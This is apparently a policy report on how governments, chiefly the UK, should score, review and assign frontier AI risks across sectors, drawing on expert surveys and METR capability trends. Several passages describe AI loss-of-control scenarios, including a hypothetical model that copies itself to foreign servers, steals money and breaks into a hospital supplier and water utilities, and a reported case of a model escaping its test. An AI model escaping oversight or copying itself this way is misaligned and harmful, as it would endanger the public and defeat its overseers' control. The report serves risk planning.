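But the government didn't have to give up scoring entirely. Under earlier guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, departments described a chronic risk as an increase over a stated period, then scored it like any other risk. Officials could give AI-assisted fraud a probability by writing it as "losses to AI-assisted fraud double by the end of 2028". They could do this for a few measurable parts of the AI risk and keep the broader discussion for the rest. Without any numbers, a minister can't tell from the analysis whether AI deserves more money than flood defences.

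The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also has a separate AI risk register. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis replied that the national register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the department's register covered the full spectrum of AI risks to the UK, including loss of control. He gave no likelihood, impact or owner for any of those scenarios. In March Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department, told Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress with transformative effects on society and national security. These answers indicate that someone in government is thinking about loss of control, but outsiders cannot tell from them how seriously the government rates the risk, or dispute the rating.

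### Is loss of control an event or a condition?

*Horizon 2* (2025), a submission by the Australian charity Good Ancestors to its government, defines loss of control as an AI system escaping human control, for example by copying itself or repeatedly improving itself. Whether this risk is acute or chronic depends on the scenario.

Suppose that in March a company finds that a model it was testing has copied itself onto rented servers in three countries. The copies steal money to pay for more servers. They break into a hospital supplier and two water companies to use their computers, and the intrusions knock out both water companies' control systems. Investigators need six weeks to find and shut down the last copies. This scenario describes an acute risk because it has a start date, victims and an obvious need for an emergency response.

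Losing control of AI is a chronic risk when it happens gradually, without any model escaping. Over ten years, banks, councils and hospitals could hand more and more decisions to AI systems and let go of the staff who used to make them. Eventually nobody would be able to run the services without the systems, or explain what the systems were doing. There would be no particular day on which people lost control, and no emergency team to send.

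The slow version makes the sudden one worse, because officials will hesitate to shut down a misbehaving system if hospitals can't work without it. The UK already treats infectious disease this way. Its planners class antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk and a pandemic as an acute one, and they expect resistance to raise a pandemic's death toll. The UK government accepted in its 2025 register that AI has implications for both chronic and acute risks, but its two examples, more misinformation and a less competitive economy, are slow.

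Loss of control over AI needs two entries. The slow version can stay in the analysis of chronic risks, but the sudden version should go into the National Security Risk Assessment, where a department would have to take responsibility for it and officials could compare it with other emergencies.

The sudden version could be scored even if an official considers it speculative. The register already scores a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, though no such mistake has ever led to a nuclear war. It also allows for wide uncertainty. For a large digital outage, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. An AI escape could be given equally wide ranges.

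### Scoring loss of control

*AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, September 2025) reported that Australian experts put the chance of losing control of AI within five years at 10–20%.

To turn a five-year chance P into a yearly one, take the chance of getting through all five years safely, find the yearly chance of safety that would produce it, and subtract that from one:

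yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/5)

A five-year probability of 10% is equivalent to 1 − 0.9^0.2, or about 2.1% a year, and one of 20% is equivalent to 1 − 0.8^0.2, or about 4.4% a year. Both five-year figures fall in the 5–25% band on the UK scale, which scores 4, the same as the new-pathogen pandemic in the 2026 register. The Strategist article also describes loss of control as similar to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence.

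The comparison is weaker than it sounds. The article reports its authors' own survey, which Good Ancestors ran and described in its submission. The 64 respondents had expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. They estimated the chance that loss of control would cause at least "moderate" harm, which meant nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million of damage in Australia, rather than the chance of a catastrophe. Nine deaths would score only 2 on the UK's impact scale. When asked separately how severe the harm would be if it happened, 54% chose the top category, more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion of damage.

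The UK method requires the likelihood and impact scores to describe the same scenario. The first answer gives the likelihood of a fairly small disaster and the second gives the impact of an enormous one, so plotting them together breaks this rule. It produces a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, the same as a pandemic. If only one in four harmful losses of control became a catastrophe, the likelihood of the catastrophe would be 2.5–5% and the likelihood score would fall to 3.

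The two-year and five-year periods cause another problem. A model that copies itself to avoid deletion might count as an accident, since no person meant it to happen, or as an attack, since something is working against its owners. UK officials would assess an accident over five years and an attack over two. With the yearly risk held constant, the choice can change the score:

| What officials are scoring | Period | Likelihood | Score |
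|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine deaths or A$20 million of damage | Five years | 10–20% | 4 |
| At least nine deaths or A$20 million of damage | Two years | 4.1–8.5% | 3 or 4 |
| Catastrophe, if one in four cases gets that bad | Five years | 2.5–5% | 3 |
| Catastrophe, if one in four cases gets that bad | Two years | 1–2% | 3 |

The yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant when models improve so quickly. If it instead doubles every year and still adds up to 20% over five years, it is about 0.7% in the first year and 11% in the fifth. The score is 4 either way, but with the second pattern a government has a few fairly safe years to prepare before a very dangerous one.

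The range of 10–20% also does not show how much the experts disagreed. It is most likely the answer option that the middle expert chose, because it matches the "highly unlikely" band on the scale from the UK's 2023 paper on generative AI, and the article's figure for access to dangerous capabilities, 40–50%, matches another band. Among all respondents, 18% put the chance at 55% or more, which would score 5.

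Good Ancestors campaigns for stronger AI safety policy and used the survey to argue for a new law and a national AI safety institute, but larger surveys have also produced high figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The Australian experts answered before April 2026, when a model first completed AISI's simulated attack, so some would probably give higher figures now.

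The estimate is good enough to justify writing a proper scenario for loss of control and asking a panel to score it, but not to serve as the score itself. A UK department that wanted to use it would first have to choose one scenario, ask for the likelihood of that exact scenario, and publish the median answer and the spread.

### Harms that nobody has thought of

Loss of control is hard to score, but people have been imagining it for decades. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle with frontier AI comes before scoring, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The paper contrasts this with medicine. A drug regulator may not know how often a new pill will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to count it. Some AI harms have not happened and nobody has thought of them, so nobody can estimate their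 probability. People also tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, a habit the researchers call the Lucretius problem.

The UK method favours disasters that resemble earlier ones, because its scenarios have to rest on evidence such as precedent or intelligence.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and a second team, made up of insurance underwriters, independently estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams repeat the process with new stories. Over time, the stories cover more of the possible catastrophes, so officials can at least debate them.

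Their model of the losses comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

In the simplest calculation, the average loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by their average cost. As an invented example, suppose a known kind of attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost £5 billion, for an average loss of £100 million a year. A second kind, which nobody has described, has a 0.5% chance and would cost £50 billion, which adds £250 million a year. An analyst who relies on past events would therefore miss most of the risk.

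American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium through central Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but the insurers could estimate their losses because they knew which buildings and workers they covered.

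This example supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate what the bomb would cost but not how likely it was. For AI, likelihood is harder to estimate than cost, and underwriters have no special record to draw on. The researchers show that their process improves on past experience alone, but only in a mathematical model that rests on assumptions about costs, not in a trial with real officials. Detailed stories can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing to readers.

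The separation of the two teams is still worth copying, partly because it guards against that danger. In the UK, the department that owns a risk both develops the scenario and scores it, and the panels become involved afterwards. A department may be tempted to write a scenario that it already knows how to handle. For new AI risks, the Cabinet Office could have one group write the scenarios and another score them, at very little extra cost.

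Other gaps need different remedies. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing frontier AI risk by cause: scientists disagree, new AI practices clash with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what everyone already recommends. They describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature and find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Making such a list mostly takes effort, so a government could start next month. Where scientists disagree, as they do on how likely a model is to escape, it should fund research and publish a wide range of estimates in the meantime. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a subject with few listed problems may just be poorly studied. A short list of AI risks for a sector is therefore weak evidence that the sector is safe.

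### What the influenza scenario got wrong

A government can identify a risk, rate it highly and still prepare for the wrong form of it, as Britain did with pandemics. Pandemic influenza had long ranked among the most serious risks on the national risk register when Covid-19 arrived. The UK government acknowledges in the register's 2025 edition that, until 2023, its reasonable worst-case scenario for a pandemic assumed an illness like influenza.

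Officials had some reason to expect a plan for flu to serve for similar diseases, because any new virus that people catch by breathing will spread quickly, cross borders easily and leave few immediate remedies. Parts of the plan did serve, but others depended on features of flu that Covid-19 lacked. The government had stockpiled antiviral drugs that work against influenza but not coronaviruses. It had based its 2011 strategy on the assumption that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, which gave officials little reason to prepare for mass testing and contact tracing. The 2017 register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, but the suggested toll was up to about 100 deaths.

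Even a perfect likelihood score would have changed none of this, because planners prepare for what is in the scenario. The Cabinet Office says it has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. The 2026 register also includes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill.

For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to build every plan around one vivid scenario. A minister who planned only for the criminal gang's attack on hospital records would buy offline backups, which would help in that case. Backups would be much less useful after a faulty update to a model that hundreds of hospitals used to sort urgent patients from routine ones, because the model would give wrong advice even with the records intact.

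Several scenarios are better than one only if they differ in ways that change the response. With diseases, the route of transmission matters most, because it determines whether masks, clean water or mosquito nets will help. With AI, the most important difference may be whether anyone can turn the system off. If a harmful model runs only in its developer's data centres, officials need a way to reach the developer and the legal power to order a shutdown. If thousands of people have downloaded the model, nobody can shut down every copy, and the money has to go into protecting the likely targets.

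## How often to review, and what should trigger an early review

The case for repeating an assessment depends on how fast the last one goes out of date. For frontier AI, the best-known measure of speed comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff give each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and compare the results with the time that skilled people need. From this they estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth over any period is then

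growth = 2^(months / 3.6)

which comes to about 1.8 times in three months, 10 times in a year and 100 times in two years.

A government report also takes time to write. Suppose officials gather their evidence, spend six months drafting and clearing the text, and then rely on it for a year. By the end their evidence is 18 months old. Time horizons have doubled five times since they collected it, a 32-fold change. Other schedules give these results:

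| Schedule | Age of evidence when the next edition appears | Growth in time horizon by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every two years, six months to produce | 30 months | About 320 times |
| Every year, six months to produce | 18 months | 32 times |
| Every year, two months to produce | 14 months | 15 times |
| Every six months, two months to produce | 8 months | 4.7 times |
| Every three months, one month to produce | 4 months | 2.2 times |

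Cutting a month from drafting keeps a report as current as cutting a month from the gap between editions, and it probably costs less. Reducing a yearly report's production time from six months to two cuts the growth it misses by more than half.

The exact multiples are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the current figure of 3.6 months is off by up to 10%, the time horizon could grow between 23 and 47 times in 18 months. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months, which would still mean sixfold growth in 18 months.

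### What a longer time horizon means for harm

An AI system with a time horizon 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. Time horizons are also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The scale is steadier above half an hour, so recent doublings are at least roughly comparable with one another.

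The measure also varies widely between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) published a list of the measure's limitations by one of its main designers, who reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to read a computer screen. Such a gap may not last long in sectors that don't depend on software, because METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields. If time horizons in one of those fields were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's software level in about 19 to 24 months.

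Progress may be slower where answers are hard to check, because developers can train a model on thousands of problems that a computer marks, but can't so easily train it on good judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. The trend is a better guide to progress in hacking than in teaching, because it is much easier to check whether an intruder got into a network than whether a lesson helped a child.

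In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) objects that real work is messier than any test. Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. These gaps are a good reason not to assume that 32-fold growth applies to work in offices and hospitals. They are less reassuring about crime, because a gang that can cheaply attack a thousand hospitals needs a system to work only occasionally, while an employer needs it to work nearly every time.

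Harm also depends on adoption and defences. A hospital's risk can rise without any new model, for instance when managers connect a two-year-old one to the booking system. It can fall even as models improve, if staff fix flaws in old software faster than attackers find them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that attention to frontier AI may crowd out basic measures such as login controls and checks on software suppliers. A review that updated only its account of the models could miss a rise or fall in risk.

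The second premise, that a single assessment is soon out of date, is therefore well supported for model capabilities and fairly well supported for cyber attacks. In health and education, it depends on facts about clinics and schools that model tests will not reveal.

### Should every sector have the same interval?

The UK's likelihood scale offers a rough way to choose an interval. Each band is about five times the one below, so a risk that keeps doubling moves up a full band after log₂5, or about 2.3, doublings. Reviewers could aim to look again before that happens. These rates of growth are invented:

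| If the likelihood of a harm doubles every | It moves up a full band in about |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 8 months |
| Year | 2 years 4 months |
| Three years | 7 years |

Hacking might belong near the top of the table and a gradual loss of skill among pupils near the bottom. How often to review also depends on how soon anyone can respond. A security team can install a fix the same week, but a school can't rewrite its exams mid-year, so head teachers could do little with a quarterly rating for education.

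There are two good arguments against separate timetables for each sector. First, ministers need to compare sectors, which is difficult if the hospital rating is from March and the schools rating is from two years earlier. Second, a sector that usually changes slowly can change suddenly. For example, a company can give every pupil in the country access to a new chatbot overnight.

A sensible compromise is to rate every sector on the same date each year and add a mid-year edition for cyber risks. For a sector where little has changed, the yearly entry could be a single page in which officials explain what they checked and why the rating stands. Nobody has tested these intervals against each other, so a government should be ready to change them after a few editions.

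### Fixed, continuous and triggered reviews

The main strength of a fixed schedule is political, because a minister can't quietly postpone an edition with embarrassing findings if its date is public. Departments can also plan staffing around it. Its weakness is that the evidence ages between editions.

A continuously updated government register would be hard to keep complete and reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is updated this way, with a dated log of additions and corrections. But each evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. For example, the page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The tests also become outdated. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A government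 register would have these problems across many more subjects, and if its entries changed every week, there would be no set day when a minister had to make a decision.

Constant updating also tempts people to react to noise. On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the software forecasts much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That measurement had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to the original forecast. They used new and harder tasks, so the comparison is loose, but a government that rewrote its assessment in March might have replaced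 one that was still sound.

The remaining option is the out-of-cycle review. Authorities already do something like it informally. New Zealand's NCSC published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) on 23 April and followed it with guidance for network defenders eight weeks later (NCSC, 2026). In Britain, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint warning to firms in May, a month after the Bank's governor raised concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026). These bodies deserve credit for acting quickly, but a system that relies on officials' instincts will work best when a danger is already in the news.

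The three approaches work better together. Staff can keep a working risk register, publish a full review based on it each year, and start an early review when a written trigger is met. The International AI Safety Report, a shared scientific assessment, has similarly added short updates between its main editions.

### Four triggers and how they fail

| Trigger | Fires too often if | Fires too late if |
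|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Measurement error pushes ordinary models over the line | Only the company can see that a model has crossed it |
| Serious incident | Officials count every crime that involved a chatbot | Victims or developers keep early cases quiet |
| Major release | Every new version counts | The developer has already used the model internally for months |
| Loss of access | Every brief outage counts | Users have no substitute by the time it applies |

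An early review triggered by a capability threshold could come late, as one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy shows. It is met when progress has dramatically accelerated, which the company defines as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. In a stock-market filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

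Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A government that waited for the company's announcement might start its review late and have no way of knowing.

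Officials also need time to act once a threshold is crossed, so they should set the trigger below the level that worries them. If a review and the response to it take nine months, time horizons that double every 3.6 months will grow about 5.7 times over that period. A government worried about models with a 40-hour horizon would have to start its review when they reached seven hours. But the margins of error are too wide for anyone to say with confidence when a model has passed seven hours. A better trigger is a test with a yes or no answer, such as whether a model can get through one of AISI's simulated networks without help.

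Serious incidents are easier to recognise. In July 2026 the UK government looked into an incident that *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* (Koopman, 2026) describes as the first known case of a model escaping from its test unaided and breaking into another firm's systems. The first incident of its kind should trigger a review even if it does little damage, because it shows that such incidents are possible. Officials can record later incidents of the same kind in the register, unless the harm passes a stated level. This rule would let them respond early to new kinds of incident without opening a review for every fraud.

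Major releases are too frequent for a release alone to trigger an early review. METR added at least seven models to its tracker between early February and early May 2026, about one a fortnight, so a government that spent six weeks reviewing each would have had three reviews running at once. Reviewers also may not be able to test the model. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had not offered AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed reports that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. A government should start a review when a new model does something on a test that earlier models could not. It should also start one if its testers lose access, because they may then miss the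 next warning sign.

Another trigger is users losing access to a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two strongest models to foreigners. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models, according to the University of Surrey. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* puts the interruption at 18 days, and a later one affecting OpenAI's models at 12. Few reviews could have reported before either ended, so an early review would mainly help prepare for the next interruption, and businesses need a fallback plan for the current one.

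To limit the work caused by false alarms, a trigger could require the review's owner to decide within ten days whether to start a full review, rather than starting one automatically. The owner would have to publish the reason for either decision.

### Two rapid reviews

Governments and their advisers can work quickly when the question is narrow. In the United States, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) is a "rapid expert consultation", a short format that the Academies also used to advise the White House early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It has chapters on the changing security landscape, how to measure risk and capability (only four pages), and how AI affects attack and defence. Such a short document can update officials on one subject, but it can't replace a comparison across sectors. Because the Academies are a private body, a consultation becomes part of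 a government review only if a department commits to responding to it.

The British case began with the June licence order. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), published on 19 August, summarises a *Financial Times* report that the Cabinet Office had told the business department to assess urgently what would happen if British consumers and firms lost access to frontier models. Lumenova sells AI governance software, so it has an interest in making such risks sound pressing, but its account of how the assessment was set up is specific. The National Security Secretariat worried that a future restriction might last longer, and officials expected to finish the assessment within weeks.

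They divided the work into two questions. The economic question was how much British firms lose if they go without a new model for even a few weeks while foreign competitors use it. The security question was whether foreigners with the latest models could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone fixed them. Both suit a rapid review because each has a defined event and a short period. The security question also covers both attack and defence, since British defenders might not have the tool the attackers were using.

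The timing was less impressive, as Anthropic's models had been back for weeks by the time of the August report. Parliament was quicker. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* describes a Commons committee report from early July that cited the American restrictions. With a written trigger, the government could have begun its review on the day the models went offline, when firms could still describe what had stopped working.

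The University of Surrey recommends that governments put the loss of frontier AI on their national risk registers. That would give the risk an owner and a written scenario, so officials could start the next rapid review by updating an existing estimate.

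## Which sectors are most exposed

A review can give every sector a short rating each year, but officials have time to study only a few in depth. National security, health care and education are natural candidates because government is responsible for all three. The largest expert survey on which sectors are most exposed ranked national security near the top, along with finance and information, which both placed above health care and education.

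### Harm to sectors that use little AI

A sector's vulnerability depends on its exposure to AI systems and its sensitivity to the harm they could do. A hairdressing chain that takes every booking through a chatbot is highly exposed but not very sensitive, because customers can book by phone if the chatbot fails.

Charities can be exposed to AI risks even if they don't use AI. In 2022 a cyber attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross compromised the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including missing people and families separated by conflict or migration. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes an expert who uses the case to argue that attacks on charities tend to do more harm than attacks on other organisations, because charities hold data on the world's most vulnerable people. The attack came before today's AI hacking tools, which could let a criminal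 try the same thing more cheaply.

Reviewers need to ask both what AI a sector uses and what other people could do to it with theirs. Counting only the AI products an organisation buys would give a charity that buys almost none a score near zero, even if it is exposed to other people's use of AI.

Experts do not always apply the terms in the same way. One member of the survey panel argued that attacks on AI systems would harm users but that users were not really exposed, since attackers target the companies that build and run the systems. Panel members also gave one combined rating for vulnerability, so two sectors could both score 4 for opposite reasons. This matters when a minister has to respond, because a hospital that relies too heavily on one AI product can use it less, while a charity that uses none can only guard its data better.

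### How 272 experts rated 14 sectors

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran the survey as a Delphi study and published it in June 2026. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The researchers adapted the 14 sectors from a standard North American industry classification.

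Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they scored every sector from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). Some changed their ratings between rounds. One expert raised the rating for education from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to failures among interacting AI systems, citing the tutoring, grading and exam-monitoring tools that schools now use.

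| Sector | Median rating for its main risks | Risks that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4–5 | Disinformation, loss of privacy |
| National security | 4–5 | Dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks |
| Finance and insurance | Similarly high | Fraud, weaknesses in AI systems, AI failures |
| Health care | 4 | Loss of privacy, discrimination, overreliance |
| Farming and manufacturing; hotels and food; arts | 2–3 | Broad effects such as job losses |

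Education's position is less clear. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release, lists information technology, finance, national security, health care and education as especially exposed. The list starts with the study's top three sectors, so education may well have come fifth, but the release does not call it a ranking. In their written findings, the researchers also single out a particular risk for health care but none for education.

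The panel separately estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. The estimate was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyber attacks at 21%. With cheap, practical measures in place, both estimates fell to 12%.

"Catastrophe" here can mean either more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, so the 21% figure is the chance of either outcome, not of a million deaths alone. Some experts read the financial threshold as $20 billion a year for five years, and one wrote that AI-assisted scams had already passed it.

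### How far to trust the ranking

The biggest problem for a government is how the study divides the economy into sectors. Its "national security" sector consists of the armed forces, and the definition does not mention intelligence or cyber security agencies. Electricity and water companies share a category with shops and warehouses, so a moderate rating for the group could hide a very high one for the power grid.

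The overall order also comes from a weighted average across the 24 risks, which tends to rank sectors with many fairly serious problems above those with a few terrible ones. With equal weights, a sector that scored 4 on every risk would average 4, while one that scored 5 on six risks and 3 on the other eighteen would average 3.5, though it might need more urgent help. Three of the 24 risks concern false or manipulative information, which probably helped raise publishers and broadcasters in the ranking.

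The panel knew more about AI than about the sectors. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant AI role or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance, but they didn't need to know how hospitals or schools work. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, 12 worked in government. The panel also wasn't a random sample. The researchers could track 826 direct invitations and referrals, of which 163 led to a completed survey, and other experts volunteered. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

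The experts agreed least in the middle of the scale. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and most experts chose the median. When the panel rated groups of people and companies, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met this test, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The experts really did disagree about the middle ratings, because the 90% rule should be easier to meet there. It allows three of the five possible answers in the middle and only two at the top. The researchers describe the same pattern for sectors, so the information sector's place near the top is fairly secure, but the order of the sectors in the middle is uncertain.

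The catastrophe figures are averages of what experts believe, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes. It is also unclear how much of the risk comes from AI. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post by one of the study's authors, asks whether the answers would have changed much if the questions had covered all sources of risk. The experts might have come to associate AI with dangers that already existed.

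A panel member raised a similar problem with a medical example. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants. The harm looks different if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients would never get. A government repeating the survey could fix this by asking how much AI worsens each risk.

The funder is a smaller concern. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, two of the bank's staff are among the 188 authors, and finance ranked near the top. But the researchers say the bank had no influence on the analysis, and they have published the data for others to check.

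Despite these weaknesses, the study is useful for deciding where to look first. It can't be used to set a budget, because vulnerability doesn't include how likely the hazard is, and the researchers did not ask which protections would work.

### National security, health care and education

It seems reasonable to choose sectors by how much harm is possible, whether government is directly responsible, and whether the people affected can protect themselves. The third criterion matters because the panel saw a wide gap between the public's vulnerability to AI risks and its ability to act on them. It gave members of the public affected by AI decisions a median score of 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk, but mostly 2 or 3 for responsibility.

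National security easily meets all three criteria. Weapons and cyber attacks could kill very large numbers of people, the state alone commands the armed forces, and citizens cannot choose another provider of national defence.

Health care is also among the most exposed sectors, at least where the state runs most hospitals. Errors can kill within hours, and an unconscious patient cannot ask which software read the scan. Where most hospitals are private, the government has less direct control, but it usually still licenses doctors and pays for many patients' care.

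Education is the hardest sector to justify including. A bad AI tutor is unlikely to kill anyone or cost billions, so the case for including schools rests on the other two tests rather than on the risk of sudden disaster. The law makes children attend, and few parents can choose the software that marks their child's work. Keeping AI out of the classroom would not end children's exposure to it. An expert interviewed by Education Week (2026) says that young people meet generative AI everywhere because so many have devices and broadband.

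Schools may also be poorly defended. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports a survey in which 84% of education organisations could not detect unusual behaviour by AI systems and 68% could not shut them off in an emergency. The survey covered 225 security and technology leaders in ten industries. If they were evenly spread, only about 22 worked in education, too few to give precise percentages.

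The Delphi study may also understate slow harms like those schools face. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity but 8th when experts named the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not capture everything experts care about, and that its thresholds are easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Education therefore deserves a chapter, though in most years it could be much shorter than the one on national security.

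### Adding finance and information

Finance is the strongest candidate for a fourth sector. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* lists fraud, market manipulation, privacy breaches and failures with wider economic effects among the dangers in finance. A review that left out finance could miss a failure at a payment company that stopped hospitals from paying suppliers. It could also miss voice-cloning scams that took the savings of thousands of pensioners, because that harm falls outside national security, health and education.

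Finance already has strong regulators, which is the usual argument for leaving it out of the review. The British financial authorities issued their joint warning in May without any national review. But strong regulators mostly make a finance chapter easier to produce, because they could write it and the review's owner could check that they had used the same scenarios and scales as everyone else.

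Information is harder because the category combines telecommunications and data processing with a very different kind of business. If a large data centre fails, hospitals, banks and schools may all lose their systems at once, and three separate chapters could each leave this out on the assumption that another covers it. Government should include these companies, perhaps together with electricity and water.

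Publishing and broadcasting are the other kind. Leaving them out would miss a serious harm, people's inability to tell what is true, which topped Canada's list of disruptions. But a government that regularly rated the reliability of its own country's news could easily use those ratings to discredit critics. It could avoid most of that danger by reviewing only foreign influence campaigns, which fit under national security, and paying independent researchers to study the rest.

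### Reviewing by type of harm instead

Some would organise the review by harm, with a chapter each on risks such as hacking or fraud, instead of by sector. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Delphi findings* supports either structure, because it presents its ratings in a grid with a row for each risk and a column for each sector. A health minister could read down the health care column to find the worst risks for hospitals, and a cyber security official could read along a row to see which sectors an attack would hurt most.

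One reason to organise reviews by risk rather than by sector is that the same dangers recur across the economy. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes sectors as facing overlapping risks more than unique ones. A model that can break into a hospital's computer systems can probably break into a university's. If three departments each estimate the model's abilities, they will duplicate work and may publish different answers. Organising by sector also leaves some harms unassigned. The paper's panel gave an 18% chance of catastrophe from AI concentrating power in a few hands, and no single sector could be responsible for that risk.

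Much of the evidence is already sorted by harm. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) groups its findings under headings such as structural discrimination and loss of control. *Global Perspective AI Incident Management Risks Responses and Gaps*, from the US standards agency NIST, applies the Delphi study's risk categories to recorded AI incidents and warns that most harmful incidents go unreported.

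But organising a review by harm makes it easier for ministers to avoid responsibility, because nobody controls a budget for "overreliance" the way health ministers control hospital budgets. A failure that is a nuisance in a shop can be fatal on a ward, and hospital staff know which failures are that dangerous. Reviewers who looked at one harm at a time could also miss how harms combine. A hospital might cope with a cyber attack or a faulty diagnostic tool, but not with both in the same week when it has lost the staff who could work without computers.

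| Way of organising the review | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|
| National security, health care and education | Fraud against the public; failures of payments, power or data centres |
| The same three plus finance and digital infrastructure | Harms that no sector owns, such as concentration of power; attacks on charities |
| Types of harm only | Several harms hitting one service together; who has to pay for the remedy |

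The best arrangement is probably for specialists to write one shared analysis of each major harm, and for departments to use it to work out the effects on their own sectors. With six harms and five sectors, this would take six shared analyses and five sector chapters, instead of 30 separate assessments, one for each combination. All the departments would start from the same estimate of what AI can do, and each chapter would still have a minister who must respond to it.

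The shared analyses could also cover organisations that have no chapter of their own. The hacking specialists would look for organisations that hold sensitive data but have weak security, and they should include a charity with half a million refugees' records.

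## Reviewing the risks to national security

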